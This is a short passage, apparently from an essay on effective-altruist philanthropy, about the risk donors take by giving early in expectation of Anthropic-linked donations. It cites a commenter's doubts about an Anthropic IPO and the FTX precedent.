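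Donors who give early because they expect this wave are also taking a risk. In the comments on *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, one reader guessed there was a 50% chance that Anthropic would never go public, and recalled how heavily effective altruists had counted on money from FTX. Anthropic did go public, but pledged shares can still lose much of their value before anyone sells them and gives the money away.
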